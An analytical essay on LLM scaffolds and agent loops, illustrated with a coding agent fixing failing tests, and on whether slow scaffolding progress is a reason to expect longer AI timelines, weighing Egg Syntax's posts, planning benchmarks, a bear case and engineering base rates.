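# How fast scaffolding for language models will develop, and whether it is a reason to expect longer AI timelines

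## What a scaffold is and why its pace enters AI forecasts

A scaffold is the software around a language model that lets the model carry out a task over many steps. It calls the model in a loop, gives it a goal, tools and some form of memory, and controls when it tries again or stops. Recent writers often call a scaffold a harness. A model together with its scaffold is an agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which write and fix programs.

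Much of the work that people have in mind when they forecast AI, such as running a series of experiments or an accounts department, can't be done in a single reply. A forecast of when AI will do such work as well as people do therefore includes a guess, stated or not, about how soon good scaffolds will exist and how much they will add to the models inside them. Some people have longer timelines for human-level AI because they think scaffolds will come late, stop improving, or never make up for what the models lack. Others expect good scaffolds to arrive on an ordinary engineering schedule, or think that better models will make the pace of scaffolding unimportant.

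### The model on its own

Without a scaffold, a language model is a program that turns text into text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's agent, describes what happens in a single call. Software translates the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and software turns them back into text. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens that one call can hold, including both input and output.

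A language model generates each token in one pass through its neural network, which leaves little room for calculation. *On the future of language models* gives the example of finding the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. The essay predicts that even a very strong model trained only on human text will almost always get this wrong if it has to answer immediately. Writing out the reasoning first helps with such problems because it spreads the work over many passes. Tools also help, because a model that can write one line of code and have a computer run it doesn't need to do the division itself.

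A bare model cannot run the code it writes. According to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), it has no loop and no memory between calls, so it answers one prompt and stops. It can output a request to run a command, but another program has to carry it out. Codex appears to remember a long conversation because the software resends the full earlier conversation with each new call.

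### One run of an agent

Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* describes a small job from start to finish. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains code, and the tests are short programs that check whether that code does what it should.

The scaffold first builds the context from its standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. Codex also adds a note on which folders the agent may write to and which one it is working in. The scaffold sends the context to the model, which outputs a request to run the test suite. The scaffold runs it, adds the printed result, which shows three failures, to the context and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a request to read two files, the code and its tests, and the scaffold adds their contents. On the third call the model outputs an edit to auth.ts and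 a request to run the tests again. All three now pass. On the fourth call the model outputs a short message that the bug is fixed. The loop ends because the message contains no request for a tool.

If the tests had failed again, the scaffold would have added the new error messages to the context and run the loop again, which is all a retry is in a simple scaffold. By default this one has no other stopping rule, and Anthropic warns that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can keep it running for a long time. A developer can cap the number of rounds or the money spent. A cap of two tool-using rounds would have stopped the job above before the edit. The developer can also forbid a tool. The scaffold then returns a refusal as the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach.

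This design works less well for longer jobs. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, Bolin notes, and every call carries the whole history. If each of 100 rounds adds 1,000 tokens, the final context holds 100,000 tokens, but the scaffold has sent about five million in total, because the total grows with the square of the number of rounds. Providers can reuse earlier computation when the beginning of the prompt stays the same, so the computation needed to run the model grows roughly linearly. The context window is a harder limit. As the history approaches it, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

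So a scaffold does several jobs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, divides it into six parts, which fit the example as follows.

| Part of the scaffold | What it does | In the test-fixing run |
|---|---|---|
| Observation interface | Turns raw signals into something the model can use | Returns the printed output of the tests |
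| Context manager | Selects what goes into each call | Assembles instructions, tool descriptions and history; summarises when space runs out |
| Control loop | Handles steps, retries and stopping | Calls the model after each result; ends when no tool request comes back |
| Action interface | Turns the model's output into an operation | Runs the test command, edits the file |
| State store | Keeps the history and the products of the work | Saves the conversation and the changed file |
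| Verification and governance | Checks and restricts what the agent does | Applies permissions and spending limits; the tests check the repair |

The last row was easy to fill in here only because someone had already written the tests. An agent that drafts a business plan has no such check, so whoever builds the scaffold must either supply one or do without. The speed of development can therefore differ between parts of a scaffold and between kinds of work. A programmer could write a crude version of the basic loop in an afternoon.

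### Scaffolding and tooling

In 2024 an AI safety writer known as Egg Syntax proposed distinguishing tooling from scaffolding. Under this proposal, tooling is whatever the model can call, such as the plugins then available in ChatGPT. Scaffolding is an outer process that calls the model, though the model still supplies most of the intelligence. The example given was AutoGPT, an early attempt at a general-purpose agent. By this definition, a scaffold has a central loop that makes the calls, and some combination of goals, memory and tools that the wider system uses. Programmers similarly distinguish a library, which their code calls, from a framework, which calls their code.

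The distinction between a tool and the scaffold's outer loop is clear enough in principle, but harder to apply in real systems. In the run above, the test command was a tool because the model requested it. If a developer set the scaffold to run the tests automatically after every edit, the same command would belong to the outer loop. A store of past events is also hard to classify, because the model reads from it and writes to it as a tool, but what it returns may determine which call the scaffold makes next. And when one agent passes part of its job to another, the second agent is a tool to the model above it, while the software that runs the second agent is a scaffold to the model below. Egg Syntax allowed for this by defining the terms relative to a particular model.

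Many people don't distinguish scaffolds from tools. AISafety.info's *What is scaffolding* calls the word a "fuzzy term" for code around a model and lists tool use among the things it makes possible. *On the future of language models* likewise counts web browsing and running software as scaffolding. Usage was still unsettled in 2026, when a contributor to Hugging Face's glossary returned from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with many conflicting explanations of the terms. In the simplest usage that holds up, a tool is something outside the model, such as a code interpreter, a browser or a search engine, and the scaffold is the software that offers the tool to the model, runs it and returns the result. "Agent" has had just as many meanings, but the developer Simon Willison now uses it to mean a model that uses tools in a bounded loop to achieve goals, which is roughly a model plus its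 scaffold.

The definition of scaffolding needs to exclude improvements to the model itself. A reader objected to Egg Syntax that people can apply the word "scaffolding", after the fact, to anything that turns out to work. If so, a prediction that scaffolding will fall short could never come true. Egg Syntax replied that breakthroughs which produce better models do not count. AISafety.info also generally leaves out fine-tuning, which changes the model's internals. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the models, which makes the exclusion harder to apply.

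### Timelines and time horizons

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as doing most cognitive work as well as people. It is best given as a probability distribution, because two forecasters can share a median date and still have good reason to plan differently. Both might give even odds by 2035, for example, while one gives a 20% chance by 2029 and the other 3%. Single dates can also be unstable. One participant in the debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* says their median for superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) is either decades or single-digit years away, depending on whom they last talked to.

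A time horizon measures an existing agent by the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and its 80% horizon will be shorter. Guo and colleagues like the measure because it rewards reliability over long stretches of work, which a test made of single questions does not.

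An agent's horizon depends on both its model and its scaffold, so a better scaffold can lengthen the horizon while the model stays the same. Anyone who forecasts by extending the trend in past horizons is therefore assuming that whatever scaffold progress contributed to the trend will continue.

### Delay, ceiling or discovery

Why might it not carry on? People who doubt scaffolds tend to run three different claims together.

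The lag claim is that adequate scaffolds will take longer to build than short timelines assume, because dependable software usually arrives years after the first impressive demonstration. If this is right, the forecast moves later by the length of the delay, or perhaps by less, since the models might not have been good enough any earlier, even with adequate scaffolds.

The plateau claim is that the gain from improving scaffolds levels off, even if good scaffolds arrive on time. A scaffold mostly supplies a model with what it needs, arranges its work and checks the results. Once it has removed the obvious waste in how people use the model, there is less left to recover. This limits what each model can do, so further progress has to come from better models. The limit hardly matters to a timeline if models improve quickly, but it matters a lot if they stall as well.

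The shortfall claim is that no scaffold will make up for certain weaknesses of current models, so a new discovery is needed. The argument is that if every step of a task depends on a kind of reasoning the model cannot do, calling the model more often only repeats the failure. Nobody can predict when a discovery will come, even as roughly as engineers can estimate when a project will finish. Someone who finds this claim plausible should therefore extend the late tail of their timeline distribution by a lot, not just shift the whole distribution later by a year or two.

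Different evidence would also count against each claim. Excellent scaffolds next year would refute the lag claim but not the other two. The plateau claim fails only if later scaffolds keep adding to what the same model can do, and the shortfall claim fails if an agent does the supposedly impossible thing without a new kind of model inside it. A slow start is consistent with all three claims. We therefore can't tell from the disappointing early agents of 2023 alone, AutoGPT among them, whether scaffolds were late, near their limit or unable to go further without a new kind of model.

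In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (June 2024), Egg Syntax argued that if language models cannot do certain kinds of reasoning, if larger models will not soon fix this, and if scaffolds do not adequately work around it, then dangerous human-level AI is at least one significant breakthrough away. The post contrasted two views. Leopold Aschenbrenner had just called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, while François Chollet held that language models would never do that work, however large they grew. Chollet and Mike Knoop had put up a $500,000 prize for solving visual puzzles that the models of the day could not solve. Eighteen months after the post, Egg Syntax wrote that essentially all of its most compelling sceptical evidence had stopped holding for the leading models within four months, although the link between general reasoning and timelines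 still stood.

One reader accepted the "if … then" but doubted the part about scaffolds. The reader pointed out that Aschenbrenner's estimate already included progress on scaffolds as part of "unhobbling", his term for removing obvious limits on how much of its abilities a model can use. As far as the reader could tell, neither Chollet nor Knoop had claimed that scaffolding outside the models would take more than two years. If nobody was claiming that, the reader asked, what reason was there to hope for longer timelines?

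## The case that scaffolding will lag or fall short

Egg Syntax suspected that scaffolds might not take language models to human-level AI. The strongest reason was that scaffolds had not become a useful approach, even though many people had worked on them and nothing obvious stood in the way. Egg Syntax expected scaffolds to improve, but saw little sign that they would make a model much better at planning and reasoning than it was on its own.

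### The argument of June 2024

The first premise of *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* is that language models lack some part of general reasoning. Egg Syntax used "general reasoning" to mean the ability to think carefully, step by step, even in unfamiliar situations. The models of mid-2024 wrote decent code and solved many maths problems, but they failed at some puzzles that people find fairly easy. Much of their apparent reasoning may therefore have only extended examples from their enormous training data.

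The evidence came from models' poor performance on three sorts of puzzle: Blocksworld, planning trips and meetings, and Chollet's visual puzzles. In Blocksworld, the solver has to rearrange a few stacked blocks by moving one at a time. Models failed almost completely when researchers disguised this puzzle by replacing the ordinary words with unrelated ones, although its logic stayed the same.

Some of this evidence was weak from the start. A reader found that the trip-planning test included a 14-day holiday with five days in Bucharest, four in London and seven in Reykjavik, which works only if each travel day counts for two cities. Egg Syntax agreed that the test had problems, and also conceded in the post that the disguised version of Blocksworld was needlessly hard for a language model because its objects could "feast" one another.

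The second premise is that larger models will not supply what is missing, at least within the next couple of orders of magnitude of scale. Egg Syntax found the evidence for this mixed. Larger models did better at ordinary Blocksworld but hardly better at the disguised version. Two AI researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, thought the problem was only that small errors add up over many steps, in which case more scale should help.

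The third premise is that scaffolds and tools do not adequately work around the gap. Together, the three premises lead to the post's conclusion that dangerous AI still needs a discovery. Egg Syntax wrote that it is hard to imagine an AI system carrying out a coup if it can't schedule a meeting with its co-conspirators.

The third premise could mean that scaffolds do not work around the gap yet, which is the lag claim, or that no scaffold could, which is the shortfall claim. The lag claim doesn't depend on the first premise, because a model could reason well and still lack good software around it. The conclusion about a missing discovery needs the shortfall claim as well as the first two premises. But Egg Syntax's main evidence was that scaffolds had disappointed for a year, which directly supports only the weaker lag claim.

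Egg Syntax did not believe the conclusion. The post gave a 65% chance that the current architecture, with scaffolds and tools, would improve until it could do original AI research, though Egg Syntax considered this estimate highly uncertain. Egg Syntax also cited evidence against the conclusion, which was that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had just got very good scores on Chollet's puzzles by combining GPT-4o with a Python interpreter.

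### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

The disappointing scaffolds were mainly two projects from the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user entered a role and a few goals, such as researching a market and saving a report. In each round, the program asked GPT-4 for its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command from a fixed list, which included searching the web, writing a file and running code. It then carried out the command and fed back the result. For long-term memory, it stored past results in a database and retrieved those that seemed most relevant.

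BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, was little more than a to-do list and three calls to a language model, run in a loop. The first call did the task at the top of the list, the second used the result to write new tasks, and the third put the list in order. The original version could only produce text, so given a task like "contact suppliers", it would write a paragraph about contacting suppliers.

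Both projects drew a lot of attention, but their agents tended to get stuck in loops. Users saw AutoGPT repeat searches or split a goal into smaller and smaller tasks without finishing any. The standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, so the model soon lost access to earlier work unless the database happened to return it. Mistakes could also be saved to memory and mislead later rounds. The only check on the agent's progress was the model's own criticism, and every round cost money.

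Language models had at first seemed very smart but short of goals and long-term memory, so adding those should have produced something impressive. When it didn't, Egg Syntax began to doubt that the models were as smart as they had seemed. Egg Syntax thought the most plausible explanation was that they had difficulty with planning and novelty.

I think this inference is weaker than it looks.

AutoGPT had goals and memory, but both were crude early versions, limited by a small context window, and it had no outside check on its work.

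Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who works on AI safety, made a related complaint about a year after GPT-4's release. He said that people who expected larger models to lead straight to human-level AI would not, when pushed, defend the claim that a big enough model could replace them at their own jobs. Instead, they usually appealed vaguely to scaffolding. He thought that nobody had spelled out what scaffolding would provide, and that the promised developments had not arrived. In his view, external memory and very long contexts had added little, and agents like AutoGPT were "curiously bad" given how capable GPT-4 was. His timelines had lengthened as a result, though he still thought that perhaps only one obstacle remained and that someone might remove it at any time.

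He also said that chain of thought, which has a model write out its reasoning, had not helped much. A reader pointed out that it had raised the score of Google's PaLM model on a set of maths problems from 18% to 57%. GPT-4 no longer seemed to gain from the technique, probably because OpenAI had trained it to reason that way by default. So a method can appear useless because the model has already been trained to use it. The complaint about vagueness is still fair, because a forecast that relies on scaffolds should specify what they will do.

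### Slow tools and a script for every task

Even if a tool makes up for something the model lacks, Egg Syntax thought there was a limit to how much the model could rely on it. Each call takes many passes through the network, plus the wait while the tool runs. Egg Syntax compared this to a computer that runs short of fast working memory and slows nearly to a halt because it has to keep fetching data from disk.

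The force of this argument about speed depends on the job. Someone who wants an instant answer will not wait for fifty tool calls, but Egg Syntax acknowledged that slow reasoning is well worthwhile in novel research. Developers have since accepted the delay in programming too. The delay would matter most for work in which nearly every small step of thought needed outside help.

Another reader of the 2024 post worried about who does the difficult part of the work, and gave the example of the Egyptian army in the 1973 war. Its commanders had scripted and drilled their units' movements so thoroughly that the army fought as if its officers were more capable than they were. The gains lasted only until the army reached the end of the script.

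A scaffold might similarly make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a job consists of two subtasks, and the model does one reliably but almost always fails at the other. A developer can select the easy cases of the second subtask, break them into pieces, have the model try many times and pass the remaining failures to a person. The agent then does useful work, but only within those limits, and the next job needs a new script. On this view, developers would never finish building scaffolds, because there are always more jobs, and much of the valuable intelligence would lie in writing the scripts, which the model can't do.

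Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, applied similar reasoning to training in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A laboratory could train a model to recognise a certain type of cell on slides prepared in the laboratory's own way, but it would then need more custom training for its next small task. Human workers are valuable because they don't need custom training for every small task.

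Software doesn't have to be narrow, though. Someone in the 2024 discussion pointed out that a text editor is a large piece of software that helps with a very broad range of work. Egg Syntax agreed that a task-specific scaffold would be poor evidence of general reasoning, but had meant general-purpose scaffolds. The loop that fixed the tests in auth.ts is also general-purpose, and only the tests were specific to the job. The script argument is therefore most convincing where each new task needs its own checks. It supports the claim that scaffolding will lag more than the claim that it will fall short, because writing checks takes work but doesn't depend on discovering anything new.

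### How the planning puzzles fell

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a long private chain of reasoning before it answers. Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it on Blocksworld. Their group had already produced much of the evidence that language models can't plan. Their main test had 600 problems with three to five blocks, each with a shortest solution of 2 to 16 steps.

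| Version of Blocksworld | Best earlier language model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Disguised with unrelated words | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Disguised with random strings | 0% | 37.3% |
| Ordinary wording, 20 to 40 steps | not given | 23.6% |

The disguised versions matter most here because they had been the best evidence that models only matched patterns. The new ability was also fragile. When Valmeekam and colleagues altered 100 problems so that they had no solution, o1-preview recognized 27 as impossible and produced a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved all 600 standard problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on average.

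The paper also mentions an earlier result that bears directly on the third premise. A language model in a loop with a program that checked whether its plans were correct had solved 82% of a subset of the ordinary Blocksworld problems. So a scaffold had worked around much of this weakness before o1 existed, although someone had to supply the checking program.

Egg Syntax revised the argument in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (November 2024), mainly because of the jump in performance on disguised Blocksworld. Egg Syntax raised the estimated probability that models with scaffolds and tools would come to do original AI research from 65% to 80%. Egg Syntax acknowledged that o1-preview used far more computation per answer than earlier models, but thought this didn't matter much to whether language models could do general reasoning at all.

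One commenter on the update had expected scaffolds to provide this kind of deliberate thought by prompting a model through the steps, but now thought that this "doesn't work easily". The commenter's explanation was that people leave out too many steps when they write, even in textbooks, so models had few complete examples to learn from. OpenAI seemed to have solved this by training on reasoning with the steps written out. The explanation fits AutoGPT well, since the scaffold asked for a plan and a criticism of the plan, but the model was not good at producing either.

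Later models did much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new planning tasks in eight domains, with Blocksworld problems of up to 477 blocks. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a separate program. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner they ran solved 234. When they replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

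The model often recognised four of the eight disguised domains, so familiarity may have helped it there. It never recognised the other four, yet the disguise made it fail only a handful more tasks in them. The conventional planners still ran on one processor core at a tiny fraction of the cost, and they remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan. But these puzzles no longer support the claim that language models can't plan.

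Scaffolds kept improving on the same kind of problem. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a system that combines agents with a formal language for planning problems. The system raised GPT-5-mini's average on four sets of planning problems from 76.6% to 91.6%, and it raised GPT-5.4 to 100% on three of the four, far above that model's scores alone. It made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, which already solved about 97% without it. The strong reading of the third premise is therefore false in this domain, and some models now plan well enough alone that scaffolding has little left to fix.

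### What Egg Syntax conceded

In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, an introduction written after April 2025 to the series of posts, Egg Syntax declared the question settled enough not to seem worth more time. Egg Syntax saw "no fundamental architectural limitation" that would keep language models from reaching human-level AI and going beyond it. If progress continued as expected, without a shortage of data or computing power, Egg Syntax gave them an 85% chance of contributing meaningfully to AI research. Egg Syntax also gave them an 80% chance of coming to do the large majority of cognitive tasks as well as a large majority of people.

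This gives up the first two premises. Models already had, or could learn, the kind of reasoning that Egg Syntax had suspected they lacked, and a new training method supplied it within months. In Egg Syntax's own experiments, models could also do scientific research in small invented worlds, though not reliably. Egg Syntax expected them to become reliable, based on trends measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents.

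The claim that scaffolding will lag still stands, because it doesn't depend on a defect in the models' reasoning. The two probabilities also have no dates attached. Someone could accept both and still expect human-level AI in the 2040s, if they thought that developing the software and checks and fitting agents into real workplaces would take that long. A planning puzzle also comes with a complete list of rules and a program that can verify the answer. A reader of the November update similarly objected that people deal with a great deal of complexity that nobody has ever written down, and that the word "scaffolding" understates how much of a human-level system's intelligence might have to go into handling it.

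### The bear case

Thane Ruthenis published *A Bear Case* in March 2025, six months after o1's release. He expected models to keep improving, but in ways less and less related to general intelligence. He predicted that training on problems with checkable answers would make them reliable tools for fixed tasks and settings, but that outside those they would "reliably fall flat on their faces".

Ruthenis's explanation was that a model has learned a large stock of templates and does well on tasks close to them. An agent has to keep working toward its goal long after its task has become more complicated than any template it started with, and Ruthenis thought models were still as bad at this as GPT-3.5 had been. Programming agents broke down once the code became complex enough, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. He thought the failure took longer to show in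 newer models only because they had more templates.

He therefore expected language models to be very useful tools, found everywhere in the economy by the 2030s. They might transform or abolish some narrow jobs, but he expected no broadly capable agents and no autonomous programmers worth ten ordinary ones. Human-level AI would need some further insight, which he guessed was 5 to 15 years away. If AI solved mathematics, though, he didn't know what would follow, and his other predictions might fail.

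Ruthenis wrote that developers kept building "ever more contrived agency scaffolds" that brought almost no improvement, and he took the need for them as evidence against the models. He argued that if a model had any seed of real autonomy, the most naive AutoGPT setup of early 2023 would have brought it out. This is a very strong form of the shortfall claim. Ruthenis treats AutoGPT as a fair test, so its failure shows that the model lacks autonomy, and adding more software only hides that.

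This test has two problems. First, a poor result with a crude scaffold doesn't prove that a model has none of a skill, because software can add a lot to a model that has part of it, as the planning results show. Second, the AutoGPT results come from 2023 models. The basic loop of a current coding agent is no more elaborate than AutoGPT's, and in some ways simpler, so if a naive loop is the right test, results from later models should count too.

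Agents have become much better at long tasks since the days of GPT-3.5, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had not improved. Willison (2026) described the arrival of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as an inflection point, after which many much harder coding problems came within reach. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reports that METR's test suite had 19 programming tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, though the results were imperfect.

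Ruthenis can answer part of this. He had already objected that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work and leave less room for error, and the browser and the compiler were very well-specified jobs. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he wrote that he was "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever". Using the models for mathematics and programming had impressed him less than he expected. He still gave a roughly 20% chance that LLMs would prove transformative or catastrophic. His comment predates the models that impressed Willison and METR, and AI has since become much better at mathematics, so that possibility deserves more weight than it did.

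Others reached a similar position from simpler failures. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, from April 2025, describes novel tasks that leading models got wrong, though an elementary schooler could do many of them. The author was certain that a model could learn any of these tasks with training, but worried that all its other training had not been enough. That suggested the model would also fail at the kind of novelty that human-level AI has to deal with. This version is harder to refute than the argument from Blocksworld, because success on any particular task may only mean that developers have trained for it. It does still predict that new models will keep failing at easy tasks they have not seen.

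The case for slow progress has held up best on whether skills carry over from checkable problems to ordinary errands. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), reasoning models became much better at mathematics, logic and coding but did not suddenly learn to book a flight or organise an event that works. One senior employee at an AI company lengthened their timelines because of this. In early 2026, many people thought that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code were starting to change this. That July, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) still listed the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI.

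## The case that scaffolding will arrive on an ordinary engineering schedule

The reader who asked Egg Syntax what reason there was to hope for longer timelines thought AutoGPT and BabyAGI had fallen short because they were first attempts. Good scaffolds are hard to engineer, and hard software problems outside AI usually take years to solve, not months or decades, so there was little reason in early 2023 to expect the first published attempts to succeed. The reader admitted to having no more concrete argument, but gave more weight to the broad record of software projects than to one disappointing year.

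One year without a useful agent is weak evidence that scaffolding will never work if development was expected to take several years. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that scaffolds will never do the job, and thinks that if they eventually will, a useful agent has a 10% chance of appearing in the first year. A year without one should then raise the 20% to about 22%. Had they put that first-year chance at 50%, the 20% should rise to 33%. Egg Syntax had expected agents with goals and memory to be impressive straight away, so the same failures looked like stronger evidence. A longer delay is stronger evidence even on an ordinary schedule. If that schedule leaves a 30% chance of having nothing useful after five years, then five years without a useful agent should raise the 20% to about 45%.

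### How long hard software takes

The reader also asked how long new software technologies usually take to go from first hype to a working product, and suggested looking at fields such as self-driving cars, virtual reality and cybersecurity.

Self-driving cars are an example of slow development. ABC7 News' *How Waymo went from secret Google project to dominant robotaxi company* traces the idea to 2004, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held an off-road race for driverless vehicles. Google started its project in 2009, according to Waymo, the company that grew out of it. In October 2020, Waymo opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 Waymo was selling 50,000 rides a week in three cities, while Uber and Apple had given up and General Motors' Cruise was in trouble.

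Chain of thought went from publication to systematic use much faster. Researchers published the technique in 2022, and OpenAI released o1-preview, which used it systematically, in September 2024. A participant in a later discussion of timelines cited this as a warning, because even such a simple idea had taken two years. They expected most work of this kind outside games, mathematics and programming to take years to decades.

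A third case comes from Chollet's visual puzzles. When he released them in 2019, he suggested that a neural network could guide a search for short programs that solve them (Chollet, Knoop et al., *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt got the first strong result from this approach with a language model.

| Technology | Start | Useful result | Delay | Same delay from spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
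| Chain of thought | First paper, 2022 | o1-preview, 2024 | 2 years | 2025 |
| Guided program search on Chollet's puzzles | Chollet's suggestion, 2019 | Greenblatt's result, 2024 | 5 years | 2028 |
| Driverless taxis | Google's project, 2009 | First public service, 2020 | 11 years | 2034 |
| Driverless taxis | Off-road race, 2004 | 50,000 rides a week, 2024 | 20 years | 2043 |

The base rate therefore puts good scaffolds anywhere from 2025 to 2043. Even for one technology, the delay nearly doubles if we choose an earlier start date and a stricter definition of "useful". "Years, not decades" covers most of the range, so the reader's reply is a good answer to people who gave up on scaffolds after a year, but it isn't a reason to expect good scaffolds by 2027.

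The right comparison probably depends on how much harm a mistake does and how easily developers can test for one. A driverless taxi has to be very safe before it can carry anyone, and another participant in the later discussion blamed regulation and liability for much of the delay. A programmer can throw away an agent's bad edit and run the tests again a minute later. Coding agents became much more useful in late 2025, about two and a half years after AutoGPT. An agent that pays a company's suppliers is more like the taxi, because its mistakes are expensive and often hard to reverse.

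The puzzle case also shows that a delay isn't always time spent on engineering. Language models that could write decent programs only became available around 2023, so for most of the five years Chollet's idea needed a better model than any available. Once one existed, a single engineer could build the software around it.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the wait needn't be long either if the real problem is a missing discovery, as the shortfall claim says. It lists the landmark discoveries behind today's language models, and the most recent are the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and long chains of thought in 2024. The gaps between them are five and two years. But the list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, so it has the same problem as the table.

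### What unhobbling already includes

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner bases his forecast for 2027 on three trends. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude. Better algorithms had contributed about as much again. The third trend is unhobbling, which means releasing ability that models already have. He thinks scaffolds, tools, longer context windows and some kinds of extra training do this. He compares it to giving a scratchpad to someone who would otherwise have to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that came to mind. Most people would do much better with the scratchpad, though they'd be no smarter. On SWE-bench, a set of real software repair jobs, he reports that GPT-4 solved about 2% by itself and 14% to 23% inside Devin, an early coding agent.

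The reader was right that the forecast already includes progress in scaffolds, so adjusting it for scaffolding risks double counting. Someone who expects good scaffolds in 2029 should add at most two years to a forecast that assumes them by 2027. If they add all six years from 2023, they count four of them twice. Optimists can make the opposite mistake if they start from 2027 and then move the date earlier because scaffolds are improving.

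Egg Syntax replied in a footnote to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* that Aschenbrenner's central graph covers only the growth of base models, and that he states in the caption that "unhobblings" are not pictured. Of the other items on Aschenbrenner's list, Egg Syntax thought training on human feedback was unlikely to help with reasoning and "posttraining improvements" was too vague to evaluate.

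The footnote is right about the graph, and I think it exposes a weakness in the forecast, because someone could accept every line on the graph and still doubt the date. Aschenbrenner predicted that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would grow by three to six orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about five. He then added unhobbling as a "step-change", without a number, and called it the hardest of the three to quantify. But unhobbling turns a chatbot into an agent, and a chatbot can't do an AI researcher's job. He admits that if unhobbling disappoints, we might be "stuck with merely expert chatbots".

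One of Aschenbrenner's guesses about unhobbling held up well. GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens of connected reasoning, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might teach a model to plan and correct itself over far longer stretches. OpenAI trained o1-preview in roughly this way and released it within months. This supports his forecast, but it is weak evidence about scaffolds because the improvement was in the model.

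### Can the shortfall claim be tested?

Egg Syntax's definition of scaffolding excludes improvements to the models themselves, so optimists can't credit scaffolds with whatever ends up working. Defenders of the shortfall claim could cheat just as easily by calling every success a breakthrough. The reader who objected to the loose use of the word also saw no good reason to put the chance of scaffolding failing above 5%. Egg Syntax replied that hardly any claim on this topic deserves more than 95% confidence.

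The definition works well for the main cases. o1 is a better model, so its success doesn't refute the shortfall claim. Greenblatt's system counts as scaffolding because he built it around GPT-4o without changing the model.

Test-time training is harder to classify. Software fine-tunes a copy of the model on each puzzle's examples just before the copy answers. Chollet and colleagues report that a team called MindsAI used it to raise the top score on the private version of Chollet's puzzles from 33% to 55.5% in 2024. The procedure runs automatically from outside the model, like a scaffold, but it changes the model's weights, so Egg Syntax's definition should probably exclude it. The distinction wouldn't matter to an employer who wanted a job done.

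A test needs a compute budget as well as a clear definition. Chollet and colleagues point out that any method based on search can score higher with more computation, so a score means little unless we know how much computation produced it. Egg Syntax's original post had allowed for this. It gave a 60% chance that the next generation of models, with Python and a simple loop, could solve 85% of the puzzles, and a footnote suggested a limit of 10,000 calls per puzzle. That prediction can be shown to be wrong because it specifies the tasks, the software, the generation of model and the budget.

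### Many routes, or one obstacle

Seth Herd, who modelled human cognition with neural networks before he turned to AI safety, told Egg Syntax that he could see many ways to scaffold around the weaknesses of language models. Several might work fairly quickly, and timelines lengthen much only if all of them fail or are slow. For example, developers could compensate for a model's poor memory for past events by storing the events in a database, fine-tuning the model on them or giving it a very long context. Herd also didn't think that long tasks require near-perfect reliability, since people manage without it by checking their work and correcting mistakes. He kept his most specific ideas private because a convincing account of how to build such a system would help people build it, which makes it hard for others to judge how many good routes there are.

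The number of routes matters less than whether they tend to fail together. If there are five independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one works is about 83%.

Now suppose that all five routes need the model to notice its own mistakes. Say there is a 60% chance that models can't do this, in which case every route fails, and that otherwise each route has a 75% chance of working. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works drops to 40%. If the routes always succeed or fail together, that chance is 30%, the same as for a single route.

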